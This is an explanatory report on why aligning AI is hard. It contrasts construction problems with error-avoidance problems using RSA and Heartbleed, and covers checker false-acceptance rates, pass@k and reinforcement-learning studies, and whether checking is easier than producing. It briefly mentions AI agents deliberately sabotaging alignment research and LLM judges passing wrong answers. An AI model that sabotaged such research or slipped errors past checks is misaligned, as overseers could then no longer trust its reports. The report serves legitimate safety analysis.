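# Which alignment problems need a hard-to-find idea, and which need the avoidance of errors

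## Two ways a research problem can be hard

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, and to establish whether a particular system does. Present methods rely heavily on people reading and judging what a system produces. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is optimistic about current models, but in *Alignment is not solved* he writes that aligning models whose actions people can no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

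In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described the aim of automating alignment research as offloading as many of the field's tasks as possible to an automated system, which would then work out how to align superintelligence. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. Part of the handover has already happened, as Leike reports that Anthropic's model Claude came to write almost all of his team's research code over 2025. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches where this leads. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to gather evidence about the next generation and combine it into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the new system is to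 be misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, the new agents are deployed and help to assess their own successors.

How well such a plan could work depends on what makes alignment research hard, and there are at least two possibilities. One is that researchers have to find a *construction*, which is an algorithm, definition, training method or proof that meets a stated requirement. A *construction problem* stays open because no known candidate works and working ones are rare among those that people or machines would try. The other possibility is an *error-avoidance problem*, in which every step is already within reach but someone may get one wrong without anyone noticing. These terms are not standard, and the field has no agreed taxonomy of this kind. This report uses the distinction for analysis and bases it on several separate arguments. Computer security has a good example of each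 kind of problem.

### Waiting for an idea: public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a key beforehand, by courier or some other safe route. This becomes impractical in a large network, because n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users need 499,500 keys. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed using one key for enciphering and another for deciphering, such that nobody could feasibly compute the deciphering key from the enciphering key. Anyone could then publish their enciphering key and keep the other private. Diffie and Hellman stated this requirement exactly, but they acknowledged that the problem of how to meet it was "still largely open".

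Unknown to them, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already been stuck at the same place. James Ellis had shown there that nothing ruled such a system out in principle. His argument used three imaginary look-up tables. The first turns the recipient's secret key K into a public key, the second turns a message P and the public key into ciphertext, and the third takes the ciphertext and K and gives back P:

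M3[M2[P, M1[K]], K] = P

With suitable entries in the first two tables, one can fill in the third so that the equation holds. But the tables would need 2¹⁰⁰ or more entries, so GCHQ wanted functions that a machine could compute and that behaved like the tables. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, recounts that the agency's chief mathematician had no objection in principle but could not see how to do it, and that several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

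Then Clifford Cocks, a few weeks into his job at the agency, heard about the problem from his mentor and worked out the basis of a solution overnight. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, puts the time at under an hour. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method at MIT in 1977, and it is now called RSA, after their initials. The method can be described in a few sentences. The recipient picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, with an exponent e = 3. The recipient also chooses a second exponent d, kept private, for which e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20; d = 7 works. To encipher the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. To decipher it, the recipient computes 31⁷ and takes the remainder again, which is 4. When the primes are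 hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper has no known practical way to find d on an ordinary computer, because that would mean factoring n.

An educated reader can follow this in a few minutes, and the experts who had missed it certainly could, but it was hard to find. Rivest and Shamir kept proposing systems, and Adleman broke 42 of them, according to *Invention & Technology*. Rivest recalls in *The Early Days of RSA* that they sometimes thought the problem was impossible to solve.

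How hard an idea is to find depends on who is looking. Cocks solved in an evening a problem that had been close to hopeless for others. He came from number theory, where it is easy to find functions that are simple to compute and hard to undo. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he adds that his mentor had put the problem to him in a very mathematical way, and that he had not realised how many people had already failed to solve it.

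### One omission in a large program

Another example of a hard problem is auditing a large piece of software such as OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Around the start of 2012, OpenSSL gained a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that its connection to another is alive. It sends a short piece of text, states the text's length, and gets the same text back. The code did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a single letter, claim to have sent tens of thousands, and receive the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the other machine's memory, which might include passwords or private keys.

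The blog post *Attack of the week* (2014) describes the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL as a simple missing bounds check. The code needed to compare two numbers, which any competent programmer knows how to do. The volunteer who wrote the feature left the comparison out, and nobody caught the omission in review. Digital Trends' *How did the Heartbleed OpenSSL bug happen* reports that the flawed code remained for more than two years, maintained by eleven people, most of them volunteers.

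Understaffing explains some of this, though not all. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has a reputation as one of the most secure operating systems. Anthropic adds in a more technical post that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old. An auditor can check such a program without a new idea, but has to ask the same dull questions everywhere they apply, because missing even one place may leave a flaw undetected.

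### How rare, and how well checked

These examples differ in how rare a working candidate is and in how reliably anyone can tell that it works. Reliability depends on the *checker*, which is whatever decides whether a candidate is accepted, such as a proof assistant (software that verifies a mathematical proof line by line), a benchmark, an experiment, or a human reviewer. A checker's false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it passes. Both rarity and reliability come in degrees, but roughly dividing each into high and low gives four cases.

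| | Working candidates are common | Working candidates are rare |
|---|---|---|
| The check is reliable | Routine work. Buying a bulb for a lamp: any hardware shop has one that fits, and it lights or it doesn't. | A construction problem. Opening a combination lock without the code: one setting in ten thousand works, and the lock opens for no other. |
| The check is unreliable | An error-avoidance problem. Preserving beans at home: the recipe is easy, but a jar with botulinum toxin in it can look and smell normal. | Both at once. Finding a cure for a bad back: few treatments work, and pain that fades by itself makes useless ones look good. |

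With the lock, a wrong guess costs a few seconds, so it pays to try more settings or to bring in more people. With the beans, a bigger batch only means more jars that might poison someone, and what helps is a better procedure or a better test. (The next section puts numbers on both.)

The closest published distinction to this one is between strong-link and weak-link problems, which Adam Mastroianni explains on his blog Experimental History. In a strong-link problem, the outcome depends on the best items, as in music, where people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. In a weak-link problem, it depends on the worst items, as in food safety. Mastroianni considers science a strong-link problem and thinks peer review does harm by treating it as a weak-link one. Wei takes much the same view of AI research in *AI research is a max-performance domain*. On this view, a researcher can have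 tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years, whereas a football defender can lose the match with one mistake.

Both are persuasive about discovery, but they assume that good work eventually gets recognised, and Mastroianni concedes that this can take longer than a human lifetime. Someone who has to act on a result next month can't wait that long. One of Mastroianni's readers comments that he uses research papers in his own work, so it matters to him that the ordinary ones are right.

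Checkers can also reject good candidates. Ralph Merkle came up with public-key cryptography as an undergraduate in 1974, before Diffie and Hellman published. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, he describes how his course teacher rejected the project proposal, and how an anonymous expert then advised a journal against the paper because it was outside the mainstream of cryptographic thinking. Another faculty member had seen its value at once. The journal published the paper after almost three years. Such errors make rare constructions even rarer, because someone has to find one and then get it past the referee.

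### Getting warmer

A third property, *partial feedback*, changes how hard the search is. A searcher has partial feedback when they can tell that an incomplete or imperfect candidate is getting closer. Suppose the combination lock has four wheels and is badly made, so that each wheel clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. A thief can now solve the wheels one at a time, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Working settings are just as rare as before, and the final check is the same.

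The MIT group had some guidance from its failed attempts. In *On the growth of cryptography*, Rivest (2026) shows one idea under the label "almost there". It starts from a scrambling operation that returns every message to its original form after p repetitions, where only the recipient knows p. The sender applies it t times, and the recipient recovers the message by applying it another p − t times. The group had no workable operation with such a secret period, but RSA has a similar structure, in which enciphering goes part of the way round a cycle, deciphering completes it, and the cycle's length is secret. Near misses like this, along with Adleman's attacks, kept leading the group back to number theory. The researchers at GCHQ from 1970 to 1973 seem to have had much less guidance.

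*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring what AI models can do, calls tasks that offer partial feedback "hill-climbable". Such tasks make good training environments, so models become good at them. These tasks are also common in benchmarks, and the essay argues that benchmark scores therefore overstate what models can do on other tasks.

An error-avoidance problem typically gives little sign that anything is wrong. OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw responded correctly to every well-formed message, so users could not have detected the missing bounds check from its behaviour in normal use.

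### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers often also sort tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones, a distinction that partly overlaps with the one in the table. Bowkis and colleagues take it from a 2024 post by Leike and treat the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

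A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. It is difficult to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise one without trouble. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. Checks on crisp tasks can also fail in practice. Whether a program compares two lengths before copying memory is a crisp question, yet for two years nobody checked for a missing comparison in the right place.

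Crisp tasks also tend to contain fuzzy ones. A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot or which patterns to flag as interesting, and that there are too many for anyone to double-check. Bowkis and colleagues agree. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving, requires somebody or something to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read the transcripts, even though the task looks crisp. This seems right, so people can't infer much about how safely they can delegate a whole project from its being labelled crisp.

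### Failures that look like failures

In 1972 GCHQ knew it had no public-key system, so it kept distributing keys the laborious way and did not rely on protection it lacked. The people running OpenSSL in 2013 thought they were protected, but many were exposed because they had followed good advice. Security professionals had been urging everyone to move to newer versions of the encryption protocol, and the newer releases of the library contained the flaw.

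Bowkis and colleagues draw the same contrast for alignment. In one kind of failure, agents and people together find no method for aligning the next system, and they know it. In another, the research looks compelling but contains critical errors, so everyone is wrongly confident that it has succeeded. (They also discuss deliberate sabotage by the agents, but set it aside.) After the first kind of failure, people can wait, keep looking, or decline to build the system. They may choose badly, for instance under commercial pressure, but they know they don't have a method. After the second, nobody sees that there is a choice to make.

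People can usually tell when a construction is missing, but not always. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers from a list add up to a given total. The problem is hard in general, but they used an easy version disguised as a hard one. In 1982 Shamir showed how to see through the disguise. Until then, cryptographers had what looked like a working construction but wasn't. Cocks concludes that a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure system. The security requirement may be clear, but often the only available check is whether skilled people have tried to break the system and failed.

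Most real problems mix the two kinds of difficulty, often in sequence. Finding RSA was a construction problem, but using it safely has been an error-avoidance problem ever since. In the toy system above, enciphering the message 2 gives 2³ = 8, which is smaller than 33, so taking the remainder changes nothing and anyone can recover the message with an ordinary cube root. Full-sized RSA has the same weakness when the exponent is small and the sender does not pad a short message. Cocks also lists a 1996 attack that recovers the secret exponent bit by bit from how long the computer takes to calculate. These attacks did not break the central idea, but careless uses of it were sometimes insecure.

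A single idea can also remove the need to avoid errors one by one. Some programming languages check every length automatically, which removes thousands of chances to forget a check. A program written in one of them ordinarily cannot leak memory as OpenSSL did. Bowkis and colleagues are looking for a comparable idea in alignment. They propose to address unnoticed errors by training agents to be reliable on hard-to-supervise tasks, but nobody yet has a method for doing this.

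## The arithmetic of searching and of avoiding errors

Two short formulas show how differently the combination lock and the jars of beans behave. Suppose that each try in a search succeeds with chance p, whatever happens on the other tries. One try fails with chance 1 − p and k tries all fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one candidate in a million works, a searcher has a 50% chance of finding one after about 693,000 tries and a 95% chance after about 3 million. Testing that many by hand is impractical, but a machine that tests a thousand candidates a second gets through 693,000 in under twelve minutes.

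Now suppose that a job has n steps and that each goes wrong with chance e, again independently. They all go right with chance

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a single error spoils a job, a job of 500 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step has about a 61% chance of success. At 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 37%. A 99% chance of success over 500 steps requires an error rate of about one in 50,000.

Many mistakes are harmless or are caught in time, so e should count only the uncaught ones that would spoil the result.

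### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

Language models are a convenient place to test the search formula, because a researcher can put the same problem to a model thousands of times and get different attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers draw N attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random k of the N include a correct one:

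1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming. They also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, where fixes are checked with the projects' own tests. An open model solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

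The simple formula fits such results badly if p is an average across problems. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems per attempt and 7.1% of them within 10,000 attempts. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved, the second figure would have been about 86%. But problems differ in difficulty, and the model solved a few occasionally and most almost never. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates how this affects the number of tries needed. If p is the same for every problem, each halving of the remaining failures takes the same number of further tries, but if many problems are very hard, each halving multiplies the total number of tries by a constant factor. Some problems may be beyond a model's reach however many tries it gets. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

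A searcher can't tell from a run of failures which situation they are in. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem do not determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited supply of problems. Forecasts of very rare successes therefore depend on assumptions about probabilities too small to have produced a success yet. People looking for an unknown alignment method are in a worse position, because they can seldom tell, before somebody finds the idea, whether the chance of finding it was one in a million or one in a trillion.

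Bringing in different searchers helps less than one might hope, because they tend to get stuck in the same places. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two models from different companies on the same mathematics problems and found that their success rates correlate at 0.80. If their failures had been independent, splitting the attempts between them would have added 5 percentage points to the share of problems solved. It added 1.6. (The same worry applies to AI researchers whose ideas resemble one another.)

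Pass@k also assumes that somebody can identify the correct attempt. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Without the answer key, the researchers had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best improvement from either method was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so both missed nearly all the extra correct answers.

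### Why rare ideas need strict checkers

Suppose a checker passes every right candidate and also passes a share f of the wrong ones, which is its false-acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, an accepted candidate is right with chance

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Suppose there are a million candidates, only one of which is right, and a checker that passes one wrong candidate in a thousand. The checker accepts the right candidate and about a thousand wrong ones, so an accepted candidate is right about 0.1% of the time. If the checker passes only one wrong candidate in a billion, an accepted candidate is right about 99.9% of the time.

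*Odds Law* (2026) gives a form that is easier to use in one's head, in which passing a check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by the true-acceptance rate divided by the false-acceptance rate. Raising odds of one to a million to even odds takes a factor of a million. As a rule of thumb, the false-acceptance rate has to be as low as the share of candidates that are right before a candidate that passes has even odds of being right, and about a hundred times lower before anyone should rely on a pass.

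| Share of candidates that work | Checker passes 1 wrong one in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |

*Chance that an accepted candidate is right, if the checker passes every right one.*

The left-hand column is the worrying one. A checker that is good enough for routine work becomes nearly worthless as the thing sought gets rarer, even if the checker itself doesn't change. The same effect limits tools that look for fabricated references in research papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool it tested are correct.

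More searching doesn't help here. In Iyengar's formula, the chance of ending up with a right answer after N tries is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where s is the share of all candidates that the checker accepts and a is the share that it accepts and that are right. Extra tries push the second factor towards 1, but a/s stays where it is. In the example with the looser checker, something has an even chance of passing within about 700 tries. The searcher may well stop there, pleased and almost certainly wrong.

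Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling in programming. They used two benchmarks that have both a short test suite and an extended one with many more tests. They counted a program as accepted if it passed the short suite and as correct if it passed the extended one. Accepted programs were wrong more often when weaker models had written them. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the single-try success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no amount of resampling could have let them match it.

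Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of tries, given a reward of 1 for a right program and a penalty of 4 for a wrong one that passed. It was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though making more tries carried no penalty of its own. The number is low because the easy problems drop out early, and on the hard problems that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The twentieth attempt at any given problem is still no worse than the first. The effect was much weaker in some model families than in others, and the researchers could not explain why.

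Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had passed. When the checker first passed a solution on the second attempt, 28% of those solutions were wrong, compared with 35% when it took three or four attempts and 49% when it took five to eight. Two AI judges put the last figure at only 24% and 13%, so each missed at least half of the wrong solutions.

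Iyengar's results suggest that a laboratory can't measure a checker's false-acceptance rate once and then rely on it. On one of the same programming benchmarks, 1.5% of the wrong programs by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, passed the short tests, compared with 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o. The stronger model wrote fewer wrong programs, but its mistakes were presumably subtler. A checker tested on today's AI systems may therefore accept a larger share of the wrong answers that their successors produce.

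A laboratory can try to make its checker stricter by using more computation on each check. *NOVA* (2026) models AI-driven discovery on the assumption that false acceptances fall as a power of that computation, and concludes that checking effort should rise as valid new finds get rarer. If the power is one, making the checker in the example a million times stricter takes a million times as much computation per candidate.

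### Splitting a search into steps

Partial feedback can greatly shorten a search. Suppose an idea has three parts, and a searcher has a one-in-a-hundred chance of guessing each part on each try. If only the complete idea can be tested, the chance of success per try is one in a million, so the search takes a million tries on average. If each part can be tested separately, the search takes about 100 tries per part, or 300 in all.

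The checker can be less strict too. If it accepts one in a thousand wrong candidates, an accepted part is right about 91% of the time, because the checker only has to pick it out from a hundred candidates. All three parts are then right about 75% of the time, compared with 0.1% when the same checker tests only complete ideas.

*MOOSE-Star* (2026) applies this to generating scientific hypotheses. A model that writes whole hypotheses by brute force has to identify the relevant earlier findings and combine them correctly in a single attempt, and its results level off with more sampling. *MOOSE-Star* proposes retrieving the findings first and then working on combining them. Researchers may not be able to split a given alignment problem this way, because they would need to know what its parts are.

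Partial feedback can also mislead. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) studies searches that explore a tree of partial solutions, with a checker deciding which branches to abandon. Keeping a dead branch only wastes some time, but the search loses the answer if the checker abandons the branch that leads to it. This risk compounds with each check, as it does with each step of a long job. If the checker has a 5% chance of making this mistake at each of 20 checks along the right path, the path survives only 36% of the time. A search guided by many small judgements therefore also depends on avoiding errors.

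### What more computation buys

A searcher with a reliable checker can simply use more computation to try more ideas. Someone trying to avoid errors has to use it to improve the checking, which helps only if the new checks catch errors the old ones missed.

In the job with 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, a checker that catches nine errors in ten cuts the effective error rate to 0.01% and raises the chance of a clean result from 61% to 95%. A second checker of the same quality raises it to 99.5% if its errors are independent of the first's, but if it misses the same errors, the chance stays at 95%. Independence matters even more in the search for a rare idea. Three independent checkers that each pass one wrong candidate in a thousand jointly pass one in a billion, which raises the chance that an accepted candidate is right from 0.1% with one checker to 99.9%. Running one checker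 three times might be no better than running it once.

Language models acting as judges turn out to share many of their errors. Iyengar examined eight of them on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the answers fooled at least six of the eight. On average the judges passed about half of the wrong answers, so if they had erred independently, only about one answer in seven would have fooled that many. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, slightly *raised* the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions called GPQA, nine calls did help. They cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised final success by up to 4.8 percentage points. Nobody could have known which case applied without measuring it. (Evidence about whether an AI system is safe can share errors in much the same way.)

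Asking a model a different question can catch more errors than repeating the same one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a model's judgement of proofs for problems from the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest. In one method, the model voted 16 times on whether a whole proof was valid. The researchers set the rejection threshold using separate, valid proofs, aiming to reject no more than 5% of valid work. Some of those proofs received 16 votes out of 16 against them, so even a unanimous vote could not count as a rejection, and the method rejected none of the 58 wrong proofs in the test. In the other method, the model first proposed specific errors and then voted 16 times on whether each was real. This method rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs, but also 2 of the 50 valid ones. It used more votes overall, but more votes could hardly have fixed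 the first method, because the model was already unanimously wrong about some valid proofs.

### Can training find anything new?

Computation can also be used to raise p. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. If this raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, a searcher needs 99.9% fewer tries. But researchers disagree about whether such training enables a model to find new solutions or only makes it produce familiar ones more often.

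Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that the base model rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. They concluded that the training does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model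 on a stronger model's worked solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) supports part of this. Yang retested nine published models at the usual limits on response length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four appeared to fall behind their base models, but only one of the nine narrowly passed a statistical test for a real crossover, and none did after correction for testing several models. Length limits were part of the problem, because base models ramble and so tend to be cut off more often than trained ones. However, failing such a test is weak evidence of no effect. Yang estimates that one of the comparisons had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real loss.

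Yang then ran a cleaner test, with a longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. In separate training runs from one small base model, all four reinforcement-trained versions fell behind at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

The loss came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve. Training improved results on most hard problems, but on these the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, one base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Average accuracy hides such a loss, but pass@k at large k is very sensitive to it.

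*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) challenges the conclusion that nothing new appears. After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. This isn't conclusive, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The second experiment is more persuasive. Updating the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight raised its pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Ordinary training mostly uses problems the model already solves, which doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve.

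In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) argues for the pessimistic view that reinforcement cannot widen what a model can solve. Liu supports this with a theorem that treats training as moving probability among a fixed list of strategies. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in average first-attempt success must make some problem less likely to be solved. If one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, this loss can be avoided. The theorem explains well why losses occur, but it doesn't support the broader claim about what a model can solve, because it assumes that no new strategy can appear.

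New strategies can apparently come from combining old ones. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to train a model to combine facts it had memorised with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced the combined skill, but only if the model had already mastered each of the two skills separately.

On balance, Yue and colleagues were right that this training can lose rare solutions, but their stronger conclusion now looks doubtful. There is no sharp distinction between a new solution and an extremely rare one, because a model that gives every text some tiny probability would eventually write any solution. For a searcher, it matters whether a solution turns up within the number of attempts they can make. All three sets of experiments that compared pass@k before and after training used models that are small by current standards,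 so their results shouldn't be read as limits on the best systems.

The difficulty for construction problems is getting training started. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempts provides no success to reinforce, so training needs some outside structure first. Chen and colleagues partly overcame this by penalising wrong attempts, but they had an answer key that could identify a right one. No answer key exists for an alignment method that nobody has found, and training probably helps most through easier problems that share some of its parts.

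## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Even without an answer key, people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. Plans to hand alignment research to AI rely on this, because people who can judge the research don't have to be able to produce it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, argued in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doubts that people could verify an AI's alignment work. Christiano's examples are mostly technical. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Confirming that general relativity explains what physicists observe is much easier than inventing the theory. Anyone with a graphics chip can measure how well it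 runs, though few companies can build one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy papers and alignment ideas, especially if they come with a convincing justification, but he grants that other people's intuitions differ about these cases.

Leike makes a similar case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also cites NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where a paper takes its authors perhaps 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions. This is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers can agree on a mistake, and because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree more than 60% of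 the time.

Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the bottle, and many supplements contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would be in trouble as well, since whoever found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. That would be bad, but it isn't evidence that alignment research is easier to judge than to do.

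Checking an answer can also be hard even when it is easier than producing one. The difference in effort determines how much work people save by delegating, but whether they can rely on the result depends on how many wrong answers they fail to catch, and a check that takes a hundredth of the effort may still miss most errors.

### What NP leaves out

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking is easier. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is in NP because a computer can check a completed grid by looking for repeated symbols. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems can't be solved quickly even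 though their solutions can be checked quickly.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that this proves nothing about research in general. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture applies only where checking is already easy.

His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Anyone can write one in seconds, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. To see why, suppose somebody had such a checker. They could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the result is "halts" and stops if it is "never halts", so either result would be wrong.

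Christiano replied that nobody has to check every program. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he needs very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, he can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts. A buyer could even accept only programs that contain no loops and never call themselves. This rule takes moments to apply and excludes every program that runs forever, but it also excludes most useful software.

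The reply works for the halting example, where obviously good candidates are plentiful, but elsewhere it makes the search longer. A laboratory that accepts only research it can easily check needs a method that works and comes with evidence its reviewers can follow. If only one working method in a thousand has such evidence, the laboratory has to search a thousand times as long.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

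Wentworth drew a narrower lesson from his example, that checking is likely to be harder than producing when the checker has to cover every possible input and an adversary may be trying to hide something. Christiano agreed that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But he pointed out that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, and that AI systems can help find it. For example, the missing comparison behind Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, but a programmer who knew where to look could have confirmed it in minutes. Similarly, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed where it failed.

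An AI system's report that it found no flaws in a program is hard to check, because no single example can prove their absence the way one can prove that a flaw exists. How reliable such a report is depends on how often the system finds flaws when they exist. Suppose that half of all programs of some kind contain a serious flaw, and that the system never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90% of the flawed programs, a program in which it finds nothing still has a 9% chance of containing a serious flaw. If it detects only half of them, the chance is 33%.

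Researchers can estimate this detection rate by planting flaws. Leike proposes a controlled trial in which each reviewer sees either an original answer or a deliberately damaged one and looks for the damage. The estimate is useful only if real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones. Leike concedes that in an early experiment on text summaries, the people planting flaws may have made them too obvious.

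Cryptographers have long known that their own failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that none exists. Bruce Schneier observes in *Schneier's Law* that amateurs and experts alike can design ciphers that they can't break themselves. They are wrong to take this as evidence that nobody else can. Schneier therefore asks designers what they have broken, which is a way of asking how often they detect flaws.

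Ordinary testing doesn't help much either. Schneier (1999) explains in *Security in the Real World* that a tester can watch a product encrypt a file and decrypt it again without learning whether it is secure. There is also no complete checklist. A homeowner can confirm that the doors and windows are locked, but one group of art thieves in California got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the same reasoning to alignment. Most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, but alignment researchers need evidence that nobody can make it do certain things.

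Wentworth also doubts that people can always confirm a flaw when someone shows it to them. His evidence is that juries are unreliable even though lawyers point out the holes in each other's arguments, but jurors may go wrong for other reasons. Christiano had asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence. Christiano's view seems stronger for software, where someone can usually run the attack and see whether it works, than for disputed arguments, which often have no such test.

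### Formal limits on checking alignment

Several papers use results like the halting proof to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers procedures that examine a system and classify it as aligned or unaligned. Ideally, such a procedure would be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three, if alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs. The rule against loops is sound and tractable but incomplete.

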